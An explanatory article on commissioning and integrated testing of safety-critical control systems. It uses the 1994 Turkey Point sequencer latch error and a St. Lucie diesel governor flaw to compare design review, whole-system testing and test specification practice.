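# Commissioning and end-to-end testing of safety-critical control systems before deployment

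## Control systems, safety functions and the steps before start-up

A control system measures a physical process and acts on it. Examples include thermostats and the equipment that regulates the pressure in a reactor or shuts off the gas when a burner goes out. A control system is safety-critical if its failure to act or a wrong action can kill people or do grave damage. Commissioning means bringing the installed system into service and showing through tests that it meets its specification. The broadest of these tests is the integrated test, or end-to-end test, in which engineers trigger a demand at the input of the assembled system and check the response at its final output, with the connected systems in place.

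A safety function is an action that must happen on demand to prevent or limit harm, such as starting an emergency pump. Many safety functions are hard to trust because they sit idle nearly all the time. Operators quickly notice when a pump in daily use breaks, but an emergency pump can be broken for years without anybody knowing because nobody has needed it.

In *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a US National Research Council committee judged the digital control equipment in nuclear plants very similar to that in chemical plants and aircraft. In the committee's view, nuclear plants differ in having to establish very high reliability under a wide range of conditions.

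### One safety function, from sensor to pump

Turkey Point is a nuclear plant in Florida with two pressurised-water reactors, Units 3 and 4. Water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure falls, water escapes and the core can overheat, so the plant has a safety function called safety injection, which pumps in more water. The details are in two documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC): *Instrument and Control* (2016), which is the plant's own safety analysis, and the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text on reactors from the same maker.

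The chain begins with three instruments that measure pressure in the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the cooling water under pressure. Each instrument feeds its own channel, with separate cables, a separate power supply and a separate rack of electronics. If the reading drops below a fixed setpoint, a comparator in the rack trips the channel by cutting the power to two relays (electrically operated switches), one in each of two duplicate sets of logic. The relay contacts are wired so that a master relay switches on only when at least two of the three channels have tripped. The master relay then switches on the slave relays, which pass the safety injection signal to the equipment.

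At Turkey Point the signal next reaches a load sequencer, a programmable controller that starts the large motors in a set order so that they do not all draw current at once. The sequencer sends the start signal to the pump. According to the plant's event report, NRC's *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995), the two reactors share four high-pressure injection pumps. Each pump can supply half the flow required in the accident analysis, so any two are enough. An injection signal on either reactor is meant to start all four.

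The two ends of this chain respond to a loss of power in opposite ways. A pressure channel that loses power trips as if the pressure had fallen, so the most likely fault produces a call for protection. The master and slave relays need power to act, so the plant monitors their supply continuously and sounds an alarm in the control room if it fails. Shutting the reactor down is easier to make safe than injecting water, because electromagnets hold the control rods up and a loss of power drops them into the core. Injection pumps need power to run. One form of injection, from pressurised water tanks called accumulators, needs neither a signal nor electricity.

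### Redundancy, voting and common-cause failure

The duplicate sets of logic, together with their power supplies and equipment, are called trains. Each train works independently, so that no single failure can defeat the safety function. The drawback of this redundancy is that every extra sensor can raise a false alarm, and a needless injection or shutdown strains the plant.

Voting is the usual compromise. Suppose each of three channels fails to respond with probability *p*, and the failures are independent. A two-out-of-three vote fails only if at least two channels fail, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 1 in 100, this is about 3 in 10,000. The same formula applies to false alarms, with *p* as the probability of a false alarm in each channel, since one wrong reading alone cannot start the pumps. A one-out-of-two vote would miss fewer real demands (1 in 10,000) but would act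 on every false alarm from either channel. Voting also lets technicians test a channel while the reactor runs. They generally put it in the tripped state first, and the two remaining channels then work as one-out-of-two.

Other plants use different voting arrangements. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes four water-level sensors in two pairs, where any one sensor trips its pair and both pairs must trip before the reactor shuts down. Equipment may not follow the voting logic in its design, however. Reliabilityweb's *Why a single safety controller failure triggered a gas turbine trip* describes a turbine that stopped when one of its three controllers failed, even though the controllers used a two-out-of-three vote. The log showed fire, gas and emergency-button signals all at once, although there was no emergency. That error was on the safe side,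 but one that prevented a necessary trip would not have appeared in the log until the protection was needed.

The arithmetic above assumes that the channels fail independently. A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several redundant parts at once. If one in ten channel failures has a cause that disables all three channels, the chance that the vote fails rises from about 3 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000. The shared cause accounts for four fifths of that chance, so adding a fourth identical channel would barely help.

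Engineers writing for the NRC explained why software made this worry more pressing. In older analogue equipment, they could usually assume that a shared failure would come from a slow process such as corrosion or wear. Software does not wear out, but an error in it is present in every copy from the first day, and identical copies that receive the same inputs tend to fail together. Such an error is a latent design flaw, meaning that it stays hidden until particular conditions occur. In *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance its staff use to review digital systems, the NRC warns that latent flaws can survive development, checking and testing, and that an unusual event can then trigger them in all the redundant parts at once.

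The standard defence is diversity, meaning a second system that works differently. US rules require every pressurised-water reactor to have backup equipment that trips the turbine and starts the auxiliary water supply if the main protection system fails to shut the reactor down. Turkey Point's backup has its own two microprocessors but takes its readings, through isolating devices, from existing instrument loops, so its diversity is mostly in the logic rather than the sensors.

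### Running a process and protecting it

Safety injection belongs to the plant's protection system. A separate process control system keeps the plant at its normal working point from minute to minute. It raises pressure with heaters and lowers it with a water spray and relief valves. The process controller runs continuously, and engineers judge it by how smoothly the plant runs. The protection system acts only when limits are crossed, and then takes a few drastic actions.

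A fault in process control can create the need for protection. The Turkey Point analysis from the NRC describes a false high-pressure reading that makes the controller open the spray or a relief valve, so the real pressure falls. The protection system then has to detect the low pressure and respond, which it can do only if the false reading has not also disabled it.

Sharing a sensor between control and protection is therefore risky. The NRC training manual gives the design rule that if a failed protection instrument upsets the plant, the protection system must still work after one further, independent failure. Three channels with a two-out-of-three vote cannot meet this rule if the controller shares one, because the two failures could leave only one working channel. Turkey Point uses separate channels for pressure control. For neutron power it has four channels, two of which must agree,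 so the controller can share one.

Where the controller does take a signal from the protection side, an isolation amplifier passes it in one direction only, so a short circuit or stray voltage on the controller's side does not affect the protection side. Federal design criteria quoted in the NRC guidance limit connections between protection and control so that they do not significantly impair safety.

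### From hazard analysis to start-up

Industries use different names for the steps before a system enters service, and the steps overlap in practice. The first is usually hazard analysis, in which a team works out what could go wrong and which safety functions the plant needs. If the team members find that a function is missing, they can still add it by changing the design documents. They can't plan for a hazard that none of them thinks of.

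The results become requirements, such as "start injection when two of three pressure channels fall below the setpoint". Good requirements also specify timing and cover difficult cases, such as a demand that arrives during a test. Gaps in the requirements are especially harmful because later checks rely on them. Verification checks that each design step matches the one before it, so it can pass a design that matches a faulty requirement. Validation checks that the result meets the real need and can catch the fault, but only if the people doing it look beyond the requirements document.

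Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has tried to count where such faults arise. For HSE's *Out of control* (2003) its staff traced 34 control-system incidents to the step at which the main cause arose, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the breakdown:

| Step at which the main cause arose | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
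| Specification | 44% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |

The sample is small, since 6% of 34 incidents is two. The analysis also first appeared in 1995, although HSE held in 2003 that its lessons still applied. The figures show where faults arose, not where they could have been found. Commissioning engineers caused few of these incidents, but a good commissioning test might have exposed some of the faults that came from specification.

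In a design review, people examine requirements, drawings, logic or code without running the finished system. They can trace a fault through conditions that would be too dangerous or too rare to create in a test, and they can ask why a designer made a choice. But because they work from a description, they cannot see faults such as a loose wire or a slow relay. A reviewer who shares the designer's assumptions will also probably overlook the same problems.

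In the factory test, which comes next, the manufacturer runs the actual cabinets and software with simulators in place of the plant. Engineers can easily try many input combinations, including ones they would not want to try near a live reactor. The test does not cover the real cables or the neighbouring systems, and the simulator is only as accurate as its designers' understanding of the plant.

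In site tests after installation, technicians check the wiring, calibrate instruments and run each pump and valve. These tests reveal crossed connections and damage from transport, but they mostly cover one item or segment at a time, so they can miss faults in how two segments interact. Protection engineers reduce this risk by making each test segment overlap the next, as the NRC manual describes. The overlap tests the connections between segments, provided that each segment behaves the same way alone as it does when connected to the others.

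At Turkey Point, the routine tests of the injection logic do not include the master and slave relays. Engineers exercise those relays in the plant's integrated safeguards test, which can show whether a signal at one end starts a pump at the other, in time and with the rest of the plant connected. However, the signal is artificial, because engineers do not break a pipe to create a real demand. Each run also takes up much of the plant, so they can try only a handful of the many possible scenarios. They repeat the test during refuelling shutdowns after the plant has entered service.

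Staged start-up is the last step. The contents list of NRC's *Turkey Point Units 6 & 7*, a safety analysis for two further reactors planned at the site, shows a typical order. Preoperational tests come before fuel loading. The operators then bring the reactor to criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself, and test it at low power. The stages gradually replace simulated conditions with real heat and reactor physics, and the operators can stop at any of them. But an uneventful climb to full power includes no pipe break, so it provides little evidence that safety injection would work.

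### Design control

All this evidence concerns one particular design. Design control is the set of rules for specifying, checking, approving and recording a design and every later change to it. It needs a fixed point of reference, which US nuclear law calls the design bases. eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* defines these as the specific functions that a piece of equipment must perform and the values or ranges chosen as reference bounds for its design.

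These rules apply even to a single setpoint. When Turkey Point's owner raised the reactors' power, engineers recalculated the setpoints of the affected safety functions from the accident analysis and known instrument errors. A technician who now finds a channel outside its tolerance must evaluate it before returning it to service. If the technician cannot reset the channel to within tolerance, the plant must declare it inoperable.

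After a change, engineers normally run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to show that what worked before still works. They must judge how much to repeat, which is hard for software because a one-line edit can affect distant functions. A fifth of the incidents HSE examined stemmed from changes after commissioning, which suggests that people often misjudge this.

### Two kinds of AI control layer

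The phrase "AI control layer" has two meanings. One is an AI controller, which is an AI system that issues or adjusts commands to physical equipment. For example, a neural network can set the fan speeds and water temperatures in a data centre's cooling plant. It has the same role there as the pressure controller at Turkey Point.

An AI safeguard layer is the set of monitors, access limits, alerts and stop mechanisms that people place around an AI system. For example, if a company lets an AI agent write and run code, a monitor can read each command before it runs, block any that would reach outside the agent's permitted files, and alert a member of staff who can halt the agent. This layer does the job of the protection system, with the monitor as the sensor, the blocking rule as the voting logic and the halt mechanism as the pump. The monitor may itself be an AI model, so the layer can contain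 the same technology it guards against.

People hold four competing views on where confidence in a safety-critical system should mainly come from. Those who favour whole-system testing argue that only running a demand through the assembled system can show that its parts work together. Those who put analysis first reply that tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible conditions, so most of the assurance has to come from hazard analysis, sound requirements and reasoning about the design. Advocates of separate protection would accept a main controller of any complexity and rely on a simple, independent system to stop it. Supporters of staged release would start where mistakes do little harm, monitor closely, and extend the system's use only as its operating record improves.

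## A design flaw that review missed: the Turkey Point load sequencers

In November 1994 a routine integrated test at Turkey Point failed. Within seven hours engineers had traced the failure to a programming error in all four of the plant's load sequencers. The error dated from the original design, and a designer, an independent verifier and the factory testers had all missed it. Supporters of each of the four views can find evidence in the incident, though not always in the same part of it.

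### What the sequencers did

Turkey Point has one sequencer for each train of each reactor: 3A and 3B on Unit 3, and 4A and 4B on Unit 4. The plant's owner, Florida Power & Light (FPL), installed them in 1990 and 1991 during an upgrade that also added two emergency diesel generators. Each was a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that runs the same control program over and over. United Controls assembled the cabinets and supplied the software. FPL told the NRC in its event report that no other utility had bought this sequencer.

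A sequencer responds to a loss of grid power, a pipe break, or both. If grid power fails, it disconnects the large loads from its section of the emergency supply within a second. It then waits for a diesel generator to start and reconnects essential equipment in blocks, beginning 16.5 seconds after the failure. If a pipe breaks while the grid is still available, the sequencer disconnects nothing and starts the emergency equipment in sequence, including a high-pressure injection pump, a low-pressure pump, cooling-water pumps and fans. If both happen together, it disconnects the large loads and then connects the emergency equipment to the diesel in sequence. Each train's injection signal also goes to both sequencers on the other reactor, so an accident on one reactor starts all four of the shared injection pumps.

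FPL also wanted the sequencers to test themselves. A switch on each cabinet had positions for automatic testing, manual testing and off. In the automatic position, the sequencer ran a cycle of simulated events that exercised its input cards, output cards and program logic without starting any real equipment. The full set had sixteen steps, five for clearing the supply and eleven for loading it. Automatic testing skipped one of the clearing steps and left its slot in the cycle empty. If a real demand arrived during a step, the specification required the sequencer to stop the test and respond.

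According to an NRC (1994) inspection report, the automatic test steps at first ran every three minutes and wore out some of the relays within about three months. FPL switched automatic testing off in December 1991, slowed it to one step an hour, and restored it on Unit 3 in November 1992 and on Unit 4 in May 1993. Engineers also missed the error during this revision of the self-test program.

### The test of 3 November 1994

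On the morning of 3 November, Unit 4 was out of service for refuelling and Unit 3 was running at full power. All four sequencers were in automatic self-test. At about 8:35 the test team simulated a loss of grid power together with a pipe break on train A of Unit 4. High-pressure pumps 4A, 3A and 3B should have started, but 3A did not.

The team recorded the failure and carried on. An hour later the 3A sequencer passed a manual test, and by one o'clock technicians had found nothing obviously wrong with it. But the sequencer had dropped out of its self-test without an alarm, as it would on receiving a real signal, and the indicator light for Unit 4's injection signal was on. The signal had evidently reached the sequencer, but the sequencer had not issued a start command.

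FPL's engineers read the logic diagrams while colleagues tried to reproduce the fault on an identical sequencer in the training centre. By 3:30 they had concluded that all four sequencers were unreliable in both test modes. By 3:45 staff had turned off all the test switches, which restored the safety function because the error had no effect when they were off.

The discovery involved some luck. Unit 3 still had grid power, so its 3A sequencer received only an injection signal from the other reactor. Only one of the sixteen steps could block that signal, and the sequencer was in that step. A day earlier, the team had simulated a pipe break on Unit 4 without a loss of power. Four of the steps could have blocked the resulting signal on Unit 4's own sequencer, but everything worked. The NRC inspectors also listed integrated tests in November 1992 and May 1993 that the plant had passed with automatic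 self-testing switched on.

While restoring equipment after the test, an operator put the switches for pumps 3A and 3B into a locked position that prevented an automatic start, although the procedure called only for stopping the pumps. Unit 3 ran at full power in this condition for 2 hours and 39 minutes, through a shift change, because the control room staff assumed that the test on Unit 4 had caused the alarms.

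### How the inhibit latched

The error was in an inhibit meant to keep the sequencer from dropping the accident pumps while the reactor might still need them. After an accident involving both a pipe break and a loss of grid power, operators eventually reset the injection signal. Without the inhibit, the sequencer would then respond as if only power had been lost. It would disconnect equipment from the power supply and reconnect it without the accident pumps. The designer added the inhibit, with a latch to hold it in place. Only the part of the program that handled a loss of power needed it, but the designer mistakenly also applied it to the part that handled a pipe break alone.

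A simplified version of the logic shows the effect. Let *T* mean that the simulated signal is present, *R* that a real injection signal is present, and *L* that the latch is set. Then:

- new *L* = *T* or (old *L* and *R*)
- start command = *R* and not *L*

If a real signal arrives with no self-test under way, the latch is clear and stays clear, so the pump starts. If a self-test runs with no real signal, the latch sets and then clears when the step ends, which does no harm. The trouble comes when the two overlap:

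| Moment | Simulated signal | Real signal | Latch | Start command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test step under way | on | off | set | none needed |
| Pipe breaks | on | on | set | blocked |
| Sequencer abandons the self-test | off | on | still set | blocked |
| Operators reset the injection signal | off | off | clear | none needed |

The sequencer stopped its self-test, as the specification required. But the real signal calling for the pump had arrived before the simulated one cleared, and it kept the latch set, which prevented the pump from starting.

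FPL found that this happened if the real signal came 15 seconds or more into a vulnerable step. Of the eleven loading steps, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 10 were vulnerable. All five simulated a pipe break together with a loss of grid power. In step 3, the simulated break was on the other reactor. Steps 6, 8 and 10 added a signal for very high pressure in the containment building, at different times.

The five affected steps each took about an hour of a sixteen-hour cycle, so a sequencer was unavailable for about 5 hours in every 16. The chance of failure in a given accident was lower, because each step blocked only one kind of signal. Steps 2, 6, 8 and 10 blocked an injection signal from the sequencer's own train, so the chance of failure was 4 in 16. Step 3 blocked a signal from the other reactor, for which the chance was 1 in 16. The error had no effect in a real accident that included a loss of grid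 power. All four sequencers ran logic with the same error, so the plant's redundancy gave limited protection against it.

### Why the designer, the verifier and the tests missed it

FPL had correctly specified that a real signal must end a self-test and start the equipment. The mistake was in the detailed logic design, unlike the specification faults that dominated the HSE's sample of incidents. FPL told the NRC that neither the designer nor the independent verifier had recognised how the inhibits interacted with the test logic.

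FPL's slides from an enforcement conference, which the NRC official Herschoff (1994) circulated afterwards in *Meeting Summary*, are more specific. People had verified the logic during testing and when responding to real signals, but nobody had reviewed the transition from one state to the other. In the simplified logic above, each state works correctly on its own. The failure depends on the order of events, because the latch carries something over from the self-test into the response. A reviewer has to follow the program through time to see the failure.

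The factory tests in October 1990 could have caught the error, but the testers fed in real signals during only some of the self-test steps. According to the slides in Herschoff, FPL had left out some self-test states because it relied on the logic reviews. The preoperational tests at the plant in July 1991 were meant instead to check the system's overall response.

The reviews had justified a shorter test programme. In *Reply to Notice of Violation*, Goldberg (1995), the head of FPL's nuclear division, wrote that the extensive testing had in turn given "a false confidence in the design review adequacy". He also conceded that FPL had adopted a complex new technology without enough expertise to review it.

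A complete test would have needed only 192 combinations, with twelve kinds of real signal tried at each of the sixteen self-test steps. FPL drew up this matrix after the event, and by its account of which steps blocked which signals, 13 combinations failed. A team with a spare sequencer could have tried them all, provided that it waited at least 15 seconds into each step before sending the signal, but it would first have had to realise that the self-test step could affect the result.

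FPL had also received an outside warning in February 1993, when the NRC sent plants a notice about a sequencer at another plant, Millstone, whose automatic test had malfunctioned. FPL closed its response in January 1994, but NRC inspectors later judged that it had not addressed automatic testing. At the enforcement conference, FPL argued that its design was different, in part because its sequencers left test mode when they processed a real signal. The specification required this, but the sequencers had just failed to do it properly.

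### The pump failure six months earlier

The same error had almost certainly kept a pump from starting before. On 5 May 1994, technicians were restoring power to Unit 3's safeguards equipment after refuelling when a faulty relay contact let through an unintended injection signal on train A, and pump 4A, on the other reactor, did not start.

FPL blamed two relays in the 4A sequencer cabinet, replaced them the next day and tested the circuit, which worked. In an inspection report from that month, the NRC (1994) called the engineering follow-up thorough. FPL also compared this failure with several others from the same refuelling period and found no common operating, maintenance or design condition.

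The latch was easy to miss. Following their procedures, the operators had reset the injection signal and the sequencer before anyone looked at the sequencer's state. Resetting the signal cleared the latch and removed the evidence. Any later test was likely to succeed, because the other reactor's signal was blocked in only one of sixteen steps. A fault that appears once and then goes away looks like a dirty contact or a worn relay, and the plant had just found a dirty contact elsewhere in the same event. Once FPL knew about the latch, its engineers could reproduce the May failure at will on the training sequencer.

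An operating record may not reveal such flaws. The sequencers had been through several real or accidental demands by then. They had worked during an accidental injection signal in March 1992 and during the loss of grid power in Hurricane Andrew that August, but automatic self-testing was off both times. They also worked when Unit 3 lost power in November 1992. FPL's event report and the inspection report disagree about whether self-testing was on that day, but the error did not affect the response to a loss of power either way. None of these successes was evidence about the dangerous combination. Only one demand produced relevant evidence, and that evidence led to a wrong diagnosis.

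Supporters of monitoring could fairly reply that evidence of the flaw appeared in May and that better records would have preserved it. A log of the self-test step running when the failure occurred would have given the engineers a strong clue.

### Two more errors

FPL switched off automatic self-testing and hired a team of consultants and controller specialists to examine the design. In a detailed review of the software documents, the team found a second error, unrelated to self-testing, involving the containment spray pumps. These pumps spray water into the building around the reactor to lower the pressure after an accident.

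The sequencer starts a spray pump 11 to 13 seconds after an injection signal if the signal for very high containment pressure is also present. If the pressure signal comes later, the pump does not start until at least 44 seconds after the injection signal. Other equipment receives a start pulse of a fixed 2 or 5 seconds, but the spray pump's pulse got shorter the later the pressure signal arrived within the 11-to-13-second slot. If it arrived between 12.886 and 12.945 seconds after the injection signal, the pulse might be too short to close the pump's circuit breaker.

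That is a window of about 60 milliseconds. FPL assumed that the pressure signal was equally likely to come at any time in a two-minute period, so the probability of it landing in the window was 0.06 ÷ 120, or 1 in 2,000. FPL also noted that operators could start the pump by hand. An ordinary integrated test is very unlikely to hit such a window.

Engineers found the third error in June 1995, while verifying the program changes that would correct the other two. It affected the breakers that feed the plant's 480-volt emergency supply. When grid power fails, the sequencer sends these breakers a pulse to open and later, at 16.5 seconds, a pulse to close. If an injection signal arrived between 15.5 and 16 seconds after the power failure, the sequencer sent an unnecessary second opening pulse. That pulse lasted one second, so it was still present when the closing pulse came. The breakers have a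 protective circuit that ignores a closing pulse in this situation and needs a new one after both signals have ended, but the sequencer never sent one.

Although the window lasted only half a second, the failure could have had wide consequences. The 480-volt supply runs the cooling fans for Unit 4's diesel generators and the motorised valves that must open before injection water can flow. FPL estimated that a partly loaded diesel would overheat after about 14 minutes without the fans. If both reactors lost grid power and both trains sent injection signals at the critical moment, all four sequencers could fail this way. FPL told the NRC that this condition could by itself have prevented a safety function, but estimated that it added only about one in 100 million per year to the risk of core damage. Its engineers confirmed the overlap on the training sequencer, after modifying the software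 to send the signals at exactly the right times.

### The independent team's verdict

The consultants agreed with FPL that the plant could run safely with self-testing off. But they thought FPL's plan for validating the sequencers was weak because it "relied almost completely on testing as the V&V [verification and validation] methodology". They believed that more analysis of the requirements and the design would have increased the chance of finding the flaw.

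This conclusion is surprising because a test found the flaw, but the team was judging the original validation plan, which did not include the integrated test of November 1994. The team's argument also has good support. The NRC inspectors confirmed the latch error from the logic drawings, so the drawings had shown it all along, and the consultants found the spray-pump error by reading.

But the people who confirmed the latch error on paper already knew where to look. Nobody had found it that way before 3 November, despite the original verification, the 1992 change to the self-test program and the notice about Millstone. The consultants knew that the program contained at least one serious mistake, but their review still missed the breaker error, which turned up about five months later. Analysis could clearly have found all three errors, but it found two of them only after a test had shown that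 something was wrong.

### How dangerous the error was

If the latch blocked the automatic start, the operators would have to start the pumps themselves. Checking for injection was already one of the emergency procedure's first steps, which operators memorize. To measure how long a manual start took, FPL had six control room crews each run three accidents with failed sequencers on the plant simulator.

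In twelve of the runs, grid power stayed on, as in the accidents that the latch error affected. The crews in these runs took between 1 minute 5 seconds and 3 minutes 15 seconds to start all the available equipment, and 1 minute 54 seconds on average. In the runs where grid power was lost, the slowest crew took about 4 minutes to get injection water flowing and 8 minutes to start everything.

For a large pipe break, that is close to the limit. The reactor's maker, Westinghouse, calculated that if injection began after 3 minutes 15 seconds, the metal cladding around the hottest fuel would reach no more than 1,922°F. FPL assumed that the fuel would then heat up by 6°F per second, reaching 2,192°F after another 45 seconds. The regulatory limit is 2,200°F, so FPL gave the operators four minutes. A generic 1988 study of a Westinghouse plant with four cooling loops had estimated that it would take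 only about one minute to reach the same limit, and about five for the fuel to begin melting.

Crews may not always be so quick. They did the 18 runs on the two days after the discovery, when a sequencer failure was probably on their minds. In routine training the previous summer, crews with a failed sequencer took 4 to 5 minutes to get all the required equipment running. Those exercises included a loss of grid power, which makes the task longer, so the comparison is not exact.

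FPL also estimated the flaw's effect on the plant's overall risk. If all four sequencers were permanently unable to respond, the expected frequency of core damage would rise by 6.3 in a million per year. FPL assumed all four were unavailable at once about a third of the time, which gives an increase of 2.1 in a million per year, or 3.2% of the baseline of 66.3 in a million.

The figure is conservative in one respect. Even if the four self-test cycles ran exactly in step, the sequencers would not all fail at once, because step 3 blocks only signals from the other reactor and the remaining vulnerable steps block only signals from the sequencer's own reactor. Two of the four high-pressure pumps should still start. But in four hours out of sixteen, neither of the damaged reactor's low-pressure pumps would start automatically, and the analysis of a large break assumes that one of them works.

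The estimate also depends heavily on the operators. According to the NRC inspectors, FPL assumed operators would fail to start the equipment in 6% of large breaks and 0.4% of small ones. Without operator action, the increase would be far larger.

Within days of the test, FPL assessed the worst case and concluded that a large break with all four sequencers blocked could damage the core even if the operators acted, and that the error could have created a substantial safety hazard. A month later, at the enforcement conference, it said that the situation had posed no undue risk to the public. This assessment drew on new calculations and took account of how rare large breaks are. In 1995 the plant reported that the equipment had not been needed in a real accident while the error was present.

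### How such flaws survive review

Review missed the flaw partly because the verifier, though independent of the designer, shared the designer's assumption that the self-test simply ended when a real signal arrived. FPL made the same assumption when it considered the warning from Millstone.

Another reason is that an interaction may not appear on any one drawing, so a reviewer can check each drawing against its own requirements, approve them all and still miss it. The inhibit was part of the logic for real events, but the signal that set it came from the logic for testing. The consultants also found information on the sequencer's logic diagrams that was missing from its ladder diagrams, which engineers use to program this kind of controller.

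The third reason is that engineers tend to think of testing as a temporary condition outside normal operation, so they do not ask what would happen if an accident began during a test. At Turkey Point, the sequencers normally ran in automatic self-test. They did not need the self-test to perform their safety function, and it required a complicated connection between the test logic and the logic for real events. Advocates of simple protection can reasonably say that FPL made its protection system less reliable by adding a feature meant to prove that it was reliable. Without the self-test, though, a failed output card could go unnoticed until the monthly manual test.

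All three reasons apply to a flaw that an integrated test exposed in October 1995 at St. Lucie, FPL's other nuclear plant (NRC, 1995). An emergency diesel generator normally runs alone in an accident, but during some tests it runs connected to the grid, and its governor, which controls the fuel supply, has to follow the grid's frequency. On Unit 2, a signal to seal the containment building switched the governor to holding its own preset frequency but did not open the breaker connecting the generator to the grid. A safety injection signal would have opened that breaker, and in earlier versions of the test that signal had always come first.

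In 1995 the staff changed the order to check the containment signal separately. The preset frequency was slightly below the grid's, so the governor cut the fuel, and the grid began to drive the generator as a motor. A protective relay detected the reversed power, but the emergency signal blocked it from disconnecting the generator. This lasted about 45 seconds, until the staff reset the signal and the relay tripped the generator. The staff found no damage.

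The flaw dated from the plant's construction. Engineers had to combine two wiring diagrams with the manufacturer's manual to explain it. The revised test had already passed on Unit 1, whose governor controls were different, and on the simulator, which evidently did not reproduce the problem. FPL did not expect this combination of conditions in any accident the plant was designed for. But it ran each diesel connected to the grid for at least an hour every month, and a containment signal during one of those runs could have damaged the generator.

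FPL asked the NRC not to cite it for a violation, arguing that its own improved test had found an old design error. The inspectors refused, pointing out that FPL had spent much of the previous 18 months studying these same features to rewrite the test and had had ample opportunity to find the error before running it.

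## The view that the finished system must be tested as a whole, and how such tests are specified

Design reviews and tests of individual parts can miss faults in how the parts work together, so regulators and engineers in several industries want the assembled system tested before anyone relies on it.

### The case for whole-system tests

US law requires a nuclear plant's owner to identify every test needed to show that safety equipment will work in service, and to run those tests from written procedures that contain the limits in the design documents. NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.68, sets out a programme that the agency's staff will accept, though owners may propose a different one.

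The staff give six main purposes for the programme, and only one is to check that the builders followed the design. Three concern the design and its analysis: to give more assurance that the design is adequate, to validate the analytical models as far as practical, and to check the assumptions used to predict how the plant will respond to accidents. The other two are to familiarise the operators with the plant and to try out their procedures. On this view, more analysis cannot replace the tests, because the tests check the analysis.

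The staff also want the startup tests in an order such that "plant safety is never entirely dependent on the performance of untested" equipment. If a plant relied on an untested pump, the pump would first be tested during an accident. Timing also matters because new equipment often fails early from defects, design errors or rough handling, and repairs are easier before the reactor has built up much radioactive material.

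The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear safety, takes a similar position in *SSG-28 Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants*. It recommends testing single components first, then integrated systems, then the whole plant, and moving from mild conditions to severe ones. It also recommends the same scope of testing for every reactor at a site, even if the designs are identical. By contrast, once the first plant with a novel feature has passed a special test of it, the NRC lets owners of later plants argue from that experience instead of repeating the test.

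These positions are easier to reconcile if a test answers both whether the design can work and whether the builders carried it out correctly at a particular plant. The first question may need answering only once, but the second arises at every plant. Even a good result can become outdated. The IAEA warns that idle time and nearby construction work can change how equipment performs after its test, especially standby equipment that seldom runs.

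Chemical plants and refineries follow IEC 61511, an international standard for the instrumented systems that shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. Its 2016 second edition requires engineers to validate the installed system from the sensors through the logic to the final devices, such as valves. They must also check how the system responds when a reading goes out of range, and when power or compressed air fails and then returns.

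In large buildings, different contractors install systems that have to work together. A smoke detector may need to start a fan, close a damper, recall a lift and unlock a door. Each device can pass its own inspection even when the connections between them do not work. The US National Fire Protection Association first issued NFPA 4 in 2015 to address this problem and has since revised it, including in a 2024 edition. NFPA 4 requires a plan for testing the responses between connected systems, while other standards cover the tests of each separate system.

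Spaceflight engineers express the same idea in the slogan "test like you fly", a working principle with no official version. They try to run the actual vehicle and software on the ground in the order, timing and configuration of the mission, because they usually cannot repair a spacecraft after launch. Some conditions, such as weightlessness, are hard to reproduce, so the engineers list how the test differs from the mission and ask what fault each difference could hide.

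The two nuclear guides are more than ten years old but still in use. The NRC reviewed its own in February 2023 and found no problems with the technical content, but decided to revise it to merge it with related guides and bring it into line with newer international standards. It planned to publish a draft by mid-2024. *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, the NRC's list of such guides, gives Revision 4 of June 2013 as the latest. The IAEA's guide dates from 2014, and *Independent Oversight of Commissioning in Nuclear New Build Projects* (2024), from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, still cites it. Older editions can also stay in use for a particular design. NRC inspectors check the format of startup test procedures for the AP1000, a recent Westinghouse reactor, against Revision 2.

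Supporters of whole-system testing accept that not every test can or should be run. Much of the NRC's guidance applies only "to the extent practical". The IAEA rules out any test that has not been analysed and found safe, that falls outside the assumptions of the plant's safety analysis, or that might damage the plant. The test team therefore needs a sound analysis before it can start, so supporters of whole-system testing accept much of the argument for putting analysis first.

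### How to write a test

Test engineers start a procedure by listing the requirements and noting which test covers each one, so that a reader can see from the list if a requirement has no test. For the requirement "start injection when two of three pressure channels fall below the setpoint", the tests must show that every pair of channels starts the pumps, that no single channel does, and that the setpoint and delay are correct. The NRC wants the procedure to identify each triggering event and the response it should produce. The IAEA wants an explicit link between each safety requirement and the quantity the team will measure.

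The specification then describes the state of the plant at the start of the test, including which pumps are running, which power supply is in use and what temporary wiring is in place. It must cover anything that could affect the result. At Turkey Point, that included the step the sequencer's self-test had reached, which the integrated tests did not control.

A test should introduce the demand as early in the chain as possible. Injecting an electrical signal into the logic cabinet is easy, but it does not test the sensor or the sensing line, the narrow tube that carries pressure to the sensor. The NRC wants response times for protection channels to include the sensors, with an allowance for the hardware between them and the process, such as sensing lines and the snubbers that damp pressure surges. Technicians must also verify that the sensing lines are clear and that the valves connecting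 them to the process are open.

At the other end, the team measures what the final device does. A logged start command does not show that a pump moved any water, and an indicator lamp may show the wrong valve position. The NRC's checks therefore cover whether the control room lights match the valve's actual position and whether a pump delivers the required flow at the design pressure. Where practical, the test should run until temperatures and pressures settle.

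Test writers set the acceptance limits in advance, partly so that nobody can argue afterwards that a borderline result is a pass. The NRC wants the plant's main designers to help set them. Both agencies want the limits to allow for measurement error. If a pump must start within 10 seconds and the timer may be wrong by 0.2 seconds, a reading of 9.9 seconds is not a pass.

The IAEA recommends sorting limits into at least two categories by importance to safety. It also accepts that a plant will sometimes be unable to meet a limit and the owner will have to change it. The owner should authorise these changes through a formal process and list the cases at the end of each stage, so that the people deciding whether to continue can see which limits have changed.

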